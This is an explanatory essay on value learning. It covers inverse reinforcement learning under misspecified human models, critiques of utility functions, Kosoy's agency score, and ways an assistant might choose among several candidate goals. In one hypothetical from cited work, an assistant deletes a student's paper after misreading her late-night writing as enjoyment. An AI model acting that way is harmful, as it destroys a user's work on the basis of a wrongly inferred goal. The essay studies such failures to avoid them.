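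Inference with a model that assumes perfect choices can fail if the person makes any mistakes. The Boltzmann model still correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, and takes every action at least occasionally. Within those limits, it doesn't matter how often she errs or whether she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. But the model recovers the full order of policies from best to worst only if she follows the Boltzmann formula. Her β can differ from the one the observer assumed.

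Suppose a woman makes 200 equally important choices, half about money and half about health. Her errors are random, but she chooses well 99 per cent of the time about money and only 55 per cent of the time about health, because she finds medical advice confusing. An observer who assumes the same β for every choice will conclude that she cares about 23 times as much about each money choice as about each health choice. An assistant with this goal would still make all 200 choices correctly if it could make each one separately. But if it had to trade them off, it would get twenty health choices wrong to get one money choice right.

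Ranking goals by score does worse here. If the reference distribution makes every list of choices equally likely, she scores 47.8 bits on the goal of choosing well about both money and health, because she gets 154 of the 200 choices right on average. On the goal of choosing well about money alone, she gets 99 of 100 right and scores 93.3 bits. The money goal scores higher and its description is no longer, so the observer concludes that she doesn't care about her health at all. The Boltzmann model's guarantee does not hold for a ranking, and an observer who uses one can mistake weak ability for a lack of interest.

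The guarantee is also limited when errors are systematic. If a woman wants to eat healthily but accepts dessert whenever someone offers it, the best action is not the one she takes most often, so the Boltzmann model infers that she wants the dessert. Using a ranking leads to the same mistake, although with a suitable reference distribution it can handle repeated errors that have no pattern.

Skalse and Abate also proved when two reward functions put all policies in the same order in a given environment. This happens exactly when we can turn one into the other by some combination of three changes:

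- multiplying all rewards by a positive number;
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average;
- adding a reward at one step and taking back its discounted equivalent at a later one, which is called potential shaping.

The agency score depends only on the order of the policies, so it is the same for all rewards that order the policies the same way. The observer has to choose between those rewards by description length.

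### Small errors with large consequences

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied what happens when a model is slightly wrong. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the distance is small, an assistant that pursues one reward can lose only a little as measured by the other. A longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combines these results with the earlier ones.

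They proved that, for any continuous model, small errors in the predicted policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward always makes a small change in the policy, as is true of the Boltzmann model. Suppose β is 1 and a person prefers one of two options by 0.01. The Boltzmann model predicts that she will choose it 50.25 per cent of the time, or 49.75 per cent if she prefers the other option by the same amount. An error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference.

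Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying, because people are unlikely to have such weak preferences about everything. But excluding reward functions close to zero does not solve the problem. A reward function can be far from zero and still express only a tiny preference, because it can include large rewards that the person receives whatever she does.

A ranking mostly avoids this problem. If the person makes twenty such choices, she gets 10.05 right on average and scores 1.3 bits on her real goal and 0.8 bits on its reverse. Describing either goal would take more bits than that, so the observer learns very little, which is better than confidently learning the wrong goal. The theorem also doesn't formally apply, because it covers models that predict one policy for each goal, whereas a ranking gives every policy a score on every goal. But small changes in behaviour can still change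 which goal the observer infers from a ranking, as one more refused dessert did in the earlier example.

The results about discounting carry over more directly. Suppose an observer assumes that a person values a reward next year at 90 per cent of the same reward now, but she values it at 89 per cent. Any reward function can be changed so that some action also brings a gain of 9,000, followed by an unavoidable loss of 10,000 a year later. At 90 per cent the gain and the loss cancel, so the observer predicts the same behaviour with or without them. At 89 per cent they leave a net gain of 100, which might outweigh everything else she cares about. Larger sums would leave a larger gain, so even a tiny difference between the two discount rates can produce an arbitrarily large error.

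Skalse and Abate proved that any mismatch in the discount rate, however small, can produce a reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. This holds for perfect choice, the Boltzmann model and any other model whose predictions don't change with such additions to the reward. They left open whether something similar is true of people who discount hyperbolically. The additions don't change the agency score either, because they don't change the order of the policies. But a typical number of around 10,000 takes about 13 bits to describe, so the penalty on complicated goals would make the altered reward at least 8,000 times less probable.

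Skalse and Abate similarly suggest that limiting the possible rewards, for example to simple ones, might avoid some of their negative results, but they warn that the limit must not exclude the true reward. A penalty on complexity has the same weakness, since it protects people with simple goals better than people with complicated ones.

### Mistakes about the world and about the options

The same difficulty arises if the observer is wrong about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the ground may be slippery. On slippery ground, a person who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one goal gives her 1 point for every step to the right, diagonal or not, while another takes away 1 point for a straight step to the right but gives 2 points for a diagonal one. Trying to step right on slippery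 ground earns an average of 1 point under both goals, so she would behave the same way under either. On firm ground, where she would never move diagonally, she would step right only under the first goal.

Whether this does harm depends on who is mistaken. If only the observer is wrong about the ground, and the assistant plans with the same wrong belief in the same place, the mistakes cancel and the assistant chooses what she would have thought best. If she wrongly believes that firm ground is slippery, and the assistant knows it is firm, the assistant needs to know her goal. A ranking based on her beliefs gives both goals the same agency score, and would favour "move right" only because it is shorter to describe.

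An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate report that Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed this kind of error to be catastrophic in some cases. It matters a great deal for a ranking, because a ranking compares a person's policy with the alternatives. Suppose a shopper who wants the cheaper brand makes twenty purchases, and on ten of them the shop has only the more expensive brand. She buys the cheaper one whenever she can. Compared with the lists of purchases that were possible, her record scores 10 bits. An observer who thinks both brands were always available counts ten errors and gives her 0.8 bits.

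### A limit on how much damage errors can do

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, but they also began with a negative result. They showed that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of observed actions, a very small error in the observer's model of the person can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward.

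In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1 and wants it to be near 0, but she wildly overestimates the value of numbers in an extremely narrow band around 1. An observer who sees her choose 1 once concludes that she likes high numbers. Yet her overall policy barely differs from the observer's model of her, because the band is so narrow that she hardly ever chooses a number in it.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because it requires a bias at exactly the actions the observer sees. The result does not apply to a ranking of her whole policy, which would still serve well the goal of choosing low numbers. The result could matter if an observer had to guess the whole policy from a few actions.

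Their positive result limits the average error. Let θ be the true values of the numbers that describe the reward, and θ′ the inferred values. Then

E‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the ones the model predicts, in the situations she actually meets. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as the value of something rises, an action that has become less attractive cannot become more attractive again. This sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues found a small grid in which moving up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

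Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is opaque, and that Hong and colleagues did not establish whether it usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, because two very small rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Finally, Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which is seldom true.

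This last assumption helps explain why the two groups disagree about discounting. Hong and colleagues, who allow only rewards that the data can tell apart, proved that a small error in the discount rate leads to a small divergence. Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every possible step, so the rewards can include gains and losses that cancel at only one discount rate.

The limit for discounting is also very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of 167 nats. A model that assumed completely random actions would diverge by at most 1.6 nats, so the limit is no help here.

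The inequality does not apply directly to a ranking, because a ranking assigns no probability to individual actions. But limiting the reward to a few numbers is similar to preferring goals with short descriptions, so the work offers some indirect support for Kosoy's penalty.

### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction on three simulated grids, each 8 by 4. A traveller could head for a goal worth 3, past lava that would trap it, or stop at a nearer point worth 1. It moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some travellers underestimated this risk and others cared too little about the future. The observer assumed neither bias and had to infer only the goal's value, within a range of 1 to 4. In all three grids, small differences between the observer's model and the traveller's behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value.

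They found the same in a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the observer has to infer where the pad is. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of the engines, and others were still learning to fly.

The researchers then collected flights from ten people, including members of their own laboratory, and trained a program to imitate the group. These pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the imitated human behaviour into a model of nearly perfect flying, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer just one number, and the improvement came from a model built on the same people's flights.

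A ranking of possible goals would probably work poorly for these pilots. Every pad position takes about the same number of bits to describe, so the complexity penalty doesn't help tell them apart, and a pilot who keeps coming down short looks more competent if the pad is assumed to be nearer. The observer could avoid this mistake by attributing a false belief about gravity to the pilot, if doing so raises the agency score by more than the number of bits needed to describe the belief.

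### Learning the errors from data

If a wrong model is risky, an observer might try to learn the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An observer who attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

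Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to represent how a person plans. Given a map and a reward function, the network predicted what the person would do, and the researchers could work backwards from observed behaviour to a reward that explained it. They used simulated people on grids with good and bad squares. Some were drawn to small immediate rewards, some looked only a short way ahead, and others underestimated or overestimated the chance of slipping.

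Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from planning, so the researchers assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. In one version, the observer also knew the person's goals on some tasks and could learn her biases from those. In the other, the observer assumed she was close to optimal, much as Kosoy assumes people are fairly competent.

Learning how people plan sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network that did the learning was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning, even when the observer knew some of the goals. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of human error did better.

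A ranking does not need to learn how a person plans, so it avoids this loss. But the finding still raises a concern for Kosoy's approach, because any working version of the agency score would have to approximate both description lengths and the share of policies that do as well as the person. Those approximations might do more harm than a crude noise model. Tasks with known goals could also help a ranking by showing how competent people usually are. The observer could then replace PreDCA's factor of 1/f with one based on evidence.

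In 2018, Sid Reddy and colleagues studied a narrower case, in which people have false beliefs about how a system responds. Someone who has never used a robotic arm, for example, may move it the wrong way. According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy's team showed that explicitly learning these beliefs made the inferred reward more accurate. This supports the part of Kosoy's method that searches over a person's beliefs as well as her goals.

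### When irrational choices reveal more

Irrational behaviour can sometimes make a goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole, with one reward above her and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice does not reveal which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the wider finding, an observer who knows what kind of irrationality to expect can learn more from irrational behaviour than from optimal behaviour.

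This advantage carries over to a ranking even if the observer does not know that the person is an optimist. Suppose she can retreat or take one of two equally dangerous routes, up or down. Retreating is the best choice whichever reward she prefers, so it scores 1.6 bits either way. Going up is the second-best choice if she prefers the upper reward, for 0.6 bits, and the worst if she prefers the lower one, for 0 bits. The risky choice is less competent than retreating, but it gives the observer some evidence about which reward she prefers.

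The gain is small because a rational person's whole policy includes what she would do if there were no hole, so an observer who knew it would not need her to be irrational. Optimism helps most when the observer has seen only a few choices, which is also when a ranking is hardest to use.

### People who are still learning what they like

All these results treat the person's way of behaving as fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (May 2026) instead study someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. An observer who assumes only that her average loss shrinks towards zero can find good actions with a simple method, which is to guess at each step that her last action is the only one that earns any reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the situation doesn't change, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than her own.

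The observer can't also learn how strong a person's preferences are. The proof uses someone who always takes the same action. She may value only that action or value all actions equally, and in both cases she loses nothing by taking it.

If her choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern instead, the observer's average error about those strengths shrinks towards zero, as long as her own errors about what she likes shrink quickly enough. The bound on this error is looser for actions she seldom takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann assumption does not describe people with limited reasoning ability, because it requires them eventually to estimate their own rewards perfectly. They prove their results mathematically and do not test them on human data.

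A ranking could misjudge a person who always takes the same action. If the reference distribution made every list of choices equally likely, the observer would confidently conclude that she prefers that action, though she may be choosing it only out of habit. A simplicity prior avoids this because it treats regularity alone as weak evidence of preference, as with the coin that always lands heads.

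## Whether a person has one utility function to find

Theorems and experiments on wrong models of error assume there is a true reward function to recover. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that people have one. They argue that a utility function at best approximates what someone prefers, and that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons. The assumption they criticise is common. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

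### Preferences that do not fit one scale

A utility function ranks all courses of events. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such ranking of the three. This leaves her open to a money pump, in which she pays a little for each trade and ends up with the option she started with. Most people who noticed this would stop trading, so it seems fair to treat one of the three choices as a mistake, although the choices don't show which one.

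Incomplete preferences are harder to dismiss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If they were equal, an extra £100 for staying would make her prefer to stay, but it doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and attribute such gaps to values that can't be compared on a common scale. They also cite empirical work showing that people have incomplete preferences.

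One argument that gaps are irrational is that she might agree to emigrate and later agree to come home with £100 less than she started with. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this answer from work by Thornley and Petersen and conclude that a rational person need not have a utility function.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes someone who won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but would trade either for a pizza with both. No utility function over toppings fits her choices. However, Kosoy's utility functions rank whole courses of events, including what the person had before. The goal "never give up a topping" fits all her choices and takes few bits to describe.

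This answers the formal objection but can produce a strange goal. In an example from the AI textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility*, Andy and Bobbie each like two jobs equally. Andy takes the one that pays $10,000 more, and Bobbie takes the one with 12 more days of holiday. If each would then gain an extra $500 by swapping, utility theory predicts that they will swap. Prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from what they have, predicts that they won't. According to the textbook, prospect theory predicts human decisions better. An observer could describe Andy as wanting to keep whatever he has. But if Andy would call his reluctance to swap irrational, the observer has made the same mistake as with the woman who accepts dessert.

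### Wants that change and selves that disagree

What people want also changes as they adapt to what is available, learn what they enjoy, and sometimes change their tastes on purpose, for instance by practising an art to appreciate it. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* allows for some of this by stating a weaker assumption, that a person's values would converge on one utility function if she had enough time and resources to reflect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant could aim at what someone would want if she were better informed, but they point out that some changes in what a person wants don't make her better informed.

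A single utility function can describe a person whose wants change. "Concerts until forty and gardening afterwards" takes only a few more bits to describe than the two wants do separately. Conflicts between the wants are harder to handle. At thirty, the person may spend everything on concerts, and at fifty wish that she had saved for a garden. An assistant could add up what she wants at each age, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it would have to decide how much weight to give each age.

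A person's wants can also conflict at a single moment. *Whose Ally Is Your Agent* (Schrage, 2026) describes a person as several selves playing a non-cooperative game. An assistant that books a meeting on a user's impulse has sided with her impulsive self against her strategic self, and she may not know that the two were in conflict.

### Asking what an assistant should do

Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that anyone who asks whether an AI system is aligned, good or safe assumes that we have more or less well-defined values. When we discuss which system to build, we also treat ourselves as agents who choose according to those values.

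This is a good reply to someone who says that people want nothing in particular, but it does not show that what they want fits on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to agree on. Their approach does not need to assume that anyone has a utility function.

### The centre of mass of the sun

Kosoy also argues that a concept can be useful without being exact. The sun's centre of mass is not well defined, because it isn't clear which particles belong to the sun and the position of each particle is slightly fuzzy. Astronomers can still use it in many calculations.

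They can do so because every reasonable way of drawing the sun's edge puts the centre in nearly the same place. Some human choices are similar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily weigh quality against cost when they buy groceries, or time against comfort when they travel, and that a single scale can work well in such narrow settings. But for the woman thinking of emigrating, one reasonable way of weighing freedom against security favours staying and another favours going. An approximate utility function is of little use there, because the answer depends on which approximation is used.

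*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* makes a related objection. It grants that an enormously complex utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but says we should ask which model is most useful and least likely to mislead us.

### Subsystems that cooperate

Kosoy considers the objection that a person consists of several agents, or wants different things at different times, and replies that these agents may behave as one because of superrationality. Superrational agents cooperate because they expect each other to reason in the same way and so reach the same decision.

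Suppose one part of a woman cares about her career and another about her family. Each week she gets one of two offers, with equal probability. A work trip is worth 3 to the career part and -1 to the family part, and a family weekend is the reverse. If either part can veto an offer, she refuses everything. If they agree in advance to accept both kinds, each part gains 1 a week on average, and she acts like a single agent who maximises the sum of the two parts' utilities.

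Kosoy finds that the best policy for exact copies of one agent in different roles maximises a weighted sum of the roles' utility functions, where each weight is the probability the agent assigned beforehand to having that role. She offers only suggestions for agents that are similar but not identical, and the parts of a person may not be very similar. Any agreement between these parts is also hard to enforce over time. A woman of thirty can leave her older self savings or debts, but her older self can do nothing for her in return, so cooperation would depend entirely on each expecting the other to reason the same way.

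The weights must also stay fixed. *Why Subagents?* points out that a market generally has no utility function, even if nobody can exploit it, because the traders' wealth, and so their influence, depends on the path the market takes. Wentworth suspects that people are more like such a committee than like a single optimizer. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* answers that efficient traders do combine into one agent, but its preferences are about which trader gets what. By the same reasoning, a person might have one utility function that refers to how well each part of her does, although it would take more bits to describe. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later post, has the alternative title "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". Completeness is a demanding condition for a person, because her parts would have to be able to make every bargain that benefited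 them all. The parts of the smoker who asks her partner to hide the lighter seem unable to make some of those bargains.

### Starting with the simplest model

Kosoy's remaining reply is that researchers should treat people as single agents until they understand that model well and can clearly see that it is inadequate. She considers the large body of work built on expected utility, including control theory and game theory, better evidence for it than any argument from axioms. She asks critics for a demonstrably better alternative, or for a specific problem that nobody can solve without one. She is willing to depart from the standard theory where this helps, and one of her examples is Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of several parties' utilities.

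As an alternative to scoring each option with a single number, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using several numbers, one for each value, or a range. They would model a decision in three stages: a person judges the options by each of her values, weighs those judgements against each other as far as she can, and then acts. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want models that also record why people value things, but describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. So Kosoy's reply is reasonable as a plan for research, but it would be a poor reason to trust a finished assistant, because someone would have to notice that the simple model was failing before the assistant acted on it.

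### What a high score requires

The ranking method requires only that some simple goal earn a high net score. The person's preferences can be incomplete or inconsistent, and she doesn't have to maximise anything. That matters because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, many utility functions are too hard for anyone to maximise.

Suppose a woman makes 100 choices that affect her freedom and her security. In 80 of them, one option is better for both, and she always takes it. In the other 20, she has to trade one for the other, and she chooses freedom ten times and security ten times, with no pattern. If every list of choices is equally likely in the reference distribution, the scores below follow from the definition.

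| Goal | Agency score |
|---|---|
| Only freedom matters | 55.9 bits |
| Only security matters | 55.9 bits |
| Both matter, freedom very slightly more | 80.8 bits |
| Both matter, security very slightly more | 80.8 bits |

Her gap hardly affects the result. If the goals that include both values take 15 bits to describe, their net scores are about 66 bits, so she clearly counts as an agent. The two best goals tie, and PreDCA gives them equal probability. It would do the same if she definitely had one of these goals but her behaviour did not show which. More observation can't break the tie, because the observer already knows her whole policy.

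Both goals wrongly imply that she is almost indifferent between freedom and security. Suppose that in each of the 20 hard choices one option also comes with £100, and that she picks that option only half the time because the money doesn't affect her decision. She still scores 80.8 bits on a goal in which freedom and security count equally and £100 breaks the tie. An assistant that accepted this goal would let £100 decide whether she emigrates.

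PreDCA's probabilities can also mislead the observer when no goal scores well, because they still add up to 100 per cent. A shopper who chooses between two brands by tossing a coin twenty times, and buys the cheaper one ten times, scores 0.8 bits on wanting the cheaper brand. If that goal takes 5 bits to describe, its net score is −4.2, and "anything will do" has the highest net score, at −2. The observer should therefore check the highest net score first, which is the purpose of Kosoy's measures of agency. Even a high score may not single out one goal, since her uniqueness conjecture was false as she stated it.

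### How one value depends on another

The critics often describe human values as too varied for any short formula. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that this variety is misleading because people hold many of their values for the sake of other values. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone wants, such as health.

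He calculates the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake and Impact(o, x) is the expected value it adds by changing the probability of another outcome x. Suppose that Miriam counts having flu as a loss of 10, and thinks that a vaccination would lower her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. The vaccination is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, even if she cares nothing for it in itself. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

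de Font-Reaulx objects that a utility function can give numbers to being vaccinated and to avoiding flu, but can't record that she wants one because of the other. Inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds vaccinations rewarding. This is less of a problem for Kosoy's method, which looks for a goal and a set of beliefs together. "Avoid illness", with ordinary beliefs about what causes illness, explains why Miriam gets vaccinated, washes her hands and avoids colleagues who cough. It takes far fewer bits than a separate want for each. If he is right, a few basic values can explain a great deal of behaviour, which is what a goal needs for a high net score. But he does not show how many basic values people have, or that they all fit on one scale.

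Values can be linked in ways other than cause and effect. Edelman and colleagues say that integrity may require both honesty and courage, and that family may matter as part of a flourishing life. They add that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from other people. A record of her actual choices would not separate these explanations, but her whole policy might, since it includes what she would do if the pressure stopped.

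### Where the person ends

So far we have assumed that the observer knows whose policy to rank. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks what counts as a person's input and output. The person's output might be muscle movements, the electrical signals that leave the brain, or only those that leave the cortex. Kosoy also asks whether inner speech counts.

Where we draw the boundary of a person can change the goal the observer infers. The person in the earlier example got nineteen £1 choices right but pressed the wrong button when £100 was at stake. If her policy consists of what her fingers do, she scores 1 bit on the goal of making money. If it consists of what her brain tells her fingers to do, the slip happened outside her, and she scores 20 bits. Similarly, a smoker's craving might count as part of her if we draw the boundary round her brain, but as something acting on her if we draw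 it more tightly.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that facts about a system alone cannot settle whether it is an agent. They say an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on the observer's choices, which together they call a reference frame. For example, an observer may or may not count a stick as part of the person holding it. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can count as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and acknowledge that they have no formal proof. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) instead defines an agent by its internal architecture, though an observer would still have to decide where that architecture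 ends.

To use Kosoy's measure, an observer has to choose a reference distribution, a programming language and a boundary, but some answers are still better than others. With a simplicity prior, the broken thermostat scores almost zero, because a very short program produces the same behaviour. Moving the boundary can change the scores more than switching languages does, because it changes which policy the observer ranks.

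Kosoy hopes to find the boundary by the same kind of scoring, which would pick out the agents among the programs that the universe is running. Abel and colleagues discuss a similar suggestion, which is to choose the frame that best explains or predicts what happens. The assistant would then identify its user as the agent with which it has the shortest and tightest causal loop, since she reads what it writes and it watches what she does. That would distinguish her from her neighbours, but the loop runs through her hands, brain and cortex, so we may still not know which of them to count as her.

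## Choosing actions when several goals fit

Several goals may fit a policy well even when the observer knows exactly whose policy to rank, and an assistant still has to act. PreDCA weights each candidate goal by 2 to the power of its net score, so the simplest approach is to average over the goals using these weights.

Suppose an assistant is managing the career of a woman who may want wealth, security or free time from her work. These goals have net scores of 12, 10 and 9 bits, so their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1 and their probabilities are about 73, 18 and 9 per cent. She could follow a bold plan of leaving her job to start a business, or a mild plan of moving to a better job at the same firm. The table shows how much each plan is worth for each goal, with doing nothing worth zero.

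| Plan | Wealth | Security | Free time | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | −30 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Mild | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.7 |

The bold plan is better for the most probable goal, but the mild plan does better on average because starting a business would be very bad for her if she wants security.

### Units that behaviour does not supply

Dividing the security values by ten makes the bold plan worth −3 for security instead of −30, and the mild plan 0.5 instead of 5. The averages become 6.9 for the bold plan and 4.9 for the mild one, so the assistant chooses the bold plan. But nothing about the woman has changed, and the security goal still ranks every policy in the same order, so its agency score is the same.

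Wealth and security are rival accounts of what she wants, so nothing she does can show how much a gain in wealth would matter if she wants only wealth, compared with a gain in security if she wants only security. If she instead had a single goal that included both money and free time, her choices could show how much pay she would give up for a day off.

The penalty on complicated goals does not determine the units either, because a short phrase can specify an enormous number. Multiplying all the security values by 10¹⁰⁰ might add 20 bits to the goal's description, making the goal about a million times less probable, but the huge values would still dominate every average. Limiting all utilities to between 0 and 1 prevents this, but a goal whose utilities span only a tenth of that range would still count for a tenth as much as one whose utilities span all of it.

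The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have studied the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. One solution is to rescale each goal so that the difference in value between its best and worst options is 1, which assumes that the most a person could gain or lose matters equally whichever goal they have. Another is to rescale each goal so that its values have the same variance across the options, which assumes that a typical difference between options matters equally. MacAskill and his co-authors favour variance, arguing that it best gives each theory equal influence.

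When the options are the two plans and doing nothing, the bold plan wins under both methods. Its average is 0.61 against 0.55 when we normalise by range, and 1.51 against 1.34 when we normalise by variance. The original units no longer affect the result, but it now depends on which options we include. If we add a disastrous plan worth −100 for wealth and 0 for the other goals, the mild plan wins under both methods, even though nobody would choose the disastrous one.

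Normalising by variance also requires a probability for each option. An observer who ranks policies already has a reference distribution that could supply these probabilities, but using it would give too much weight to difficult goals. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. If half of all policies succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it makes success worth 2. If one policy in a million succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.001, and success becomes worth about 1,000. An assistant that could achieve either goal would nearly always pursue the harder one.

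### Planning for the worst case

The assistant could instead choose the plan whose worst result is best. The bold plan's worst value is −30 and the mild plan's is 5, so the assistant would choose the mild plan. Dividing the security values by ten does not change this choice.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this rule to a robot whose designer had left lava out of its reward function. The designer wrote a reward for reaching a target while keeping off the grass, and tested it only on maps without lava. Many reward functions would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, including some that penalised lava heavily. The robot treated all of these as possible and planned for the worst of them. On new maps where lava covered about 5 per cent of the ground, it drove into lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally.

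If a person has never encountered lava, an observer who ranks policies would give the same agency score to goals that differ only about lava. A goal that includes avoiding lava takes more bits to describe than one that ignores it. If it takes eight more, it would be 256 times less probable, so a robot that averages over the possible goals might still enter the lava. Planning for the worst case would keep the robot out, as long as it still counted avoiding lava among the possible goals. Knowing the person's whole policy would settle whether she wants to avoid lava, since the policy includes what she would do if she saw it.

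The rule also depends on what counts as zero. If we measure every value from the bold plan instead of from doing nothing, the bold plan is worth 0 on all three goals and the mild plan is worth −4, 35 and 3, so the bold plan now has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that whichever option we set to zero will win unless another is better on every goal. They compared several reference points, and the robot did best when they used the average of what it would have encountered on the original maps. They suspect this was because the new maps were similar to the original ones.

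An assistant can also be cautious about each step or about a plan as a whole. Suppose one step of a plan is worth 5 for wealth and −1 for security, and the other step is worth −1 for wealth and 5 for security. The whole plan is worth 4 whichever of the two goals the person has. But an assistant that assumes the worst at each step values the plan at −2, so it does nothing. In the lava experiments, caution at each step worked better, probably because the robot considered only a sample of possible rewards and no single one of them penalised every danger.

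Planning for the worst case ignores how probable each goal is, so even a very unlikely goal can determine the assistant's action. Sampling goals according to their probabilities reduces this problem but can miss important goals. A sample of ten from the career example would leave out security about 13 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

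A milder rule penalises plans whose value varies a lot between goals. *Inverse Reward Design* and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) both describe risk-averse planning this way. If the assistant subtracts one standard deviation from each plan's average, the mild plan scores higher, 2.8 to 1.7, even after we divide the security values by ten. A different divisor could still change the result.

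### Bargaining between the goals

Nash bargaining treats the candidate goals as parties who must agree on a plan or receive a fixed outcome. It considers only plans that are better than this outcome for every party, and picks the one with the largest product of gains. If the fixed outcome is doing nothing, the bold plan is unacceptable because it is worse for security. The mild plan's gains multiply to 6 × 5 × 5 = 150. Dividing the security values by ten reduces this product to 15, but the mild plan is still the only acceptable one. So Nash bargaining doesn't need the goals to be measured in common units.

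We can give more probable goals more influence by raising each gain to the power of the goal's weight. But any goal on the list can still block a plan. Suppose the assistant adds the possibility that the woman wants to be as poor as possible, with a probability of one in a billion. Both plans make her richer, so neither is acceptable and the assistant does nothing. To avoid this, it has to leave out very improbable goals, and its choice may then depend on the probability cutoff it uses.

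### Acting only where the goals agree

An assistant could also take an action only when every candidate goal favours it. All three goals favour the mild plan over doing nothing, so the assistant can carry it out. This rule needs neither weights nor units. But it doesn't settle the choice between the mild and bold plans, because the bold plan is better for wealth.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe two ways to narrow down options when there are several utilities. One removes an option only if another dominates it, and the other keeps only options that are best for at least one utility. The second can discard good compromises. For example, a plan worth 9 for wealth and 4 for each of the other goals is not the best for any goal, so the second method would discard it, even though it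 has a higher weighted average than the bold and mild plans in both sets of units.

### Asking the person

The assistant could ask the woman which plan she prefers. If she always answers correctly, she will choose the bold plan if she wants wealth and the mild plan otherwise. Asking then yields 8.6 on average in the original units, compared with 5.7 for choosing the mild plan without asking. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the burden of doing so is less than 2.9. If there is no burden, it is worthwhile as long as she answers wrongly less than about 30 per cent of the time.

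Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximising the average of the candidate goals is the same as pursuing that average as a single goal. The average is therefore enough for choosing a plan now, but an assistant has to keep the candidates separate to detect whether it has anything to ask.

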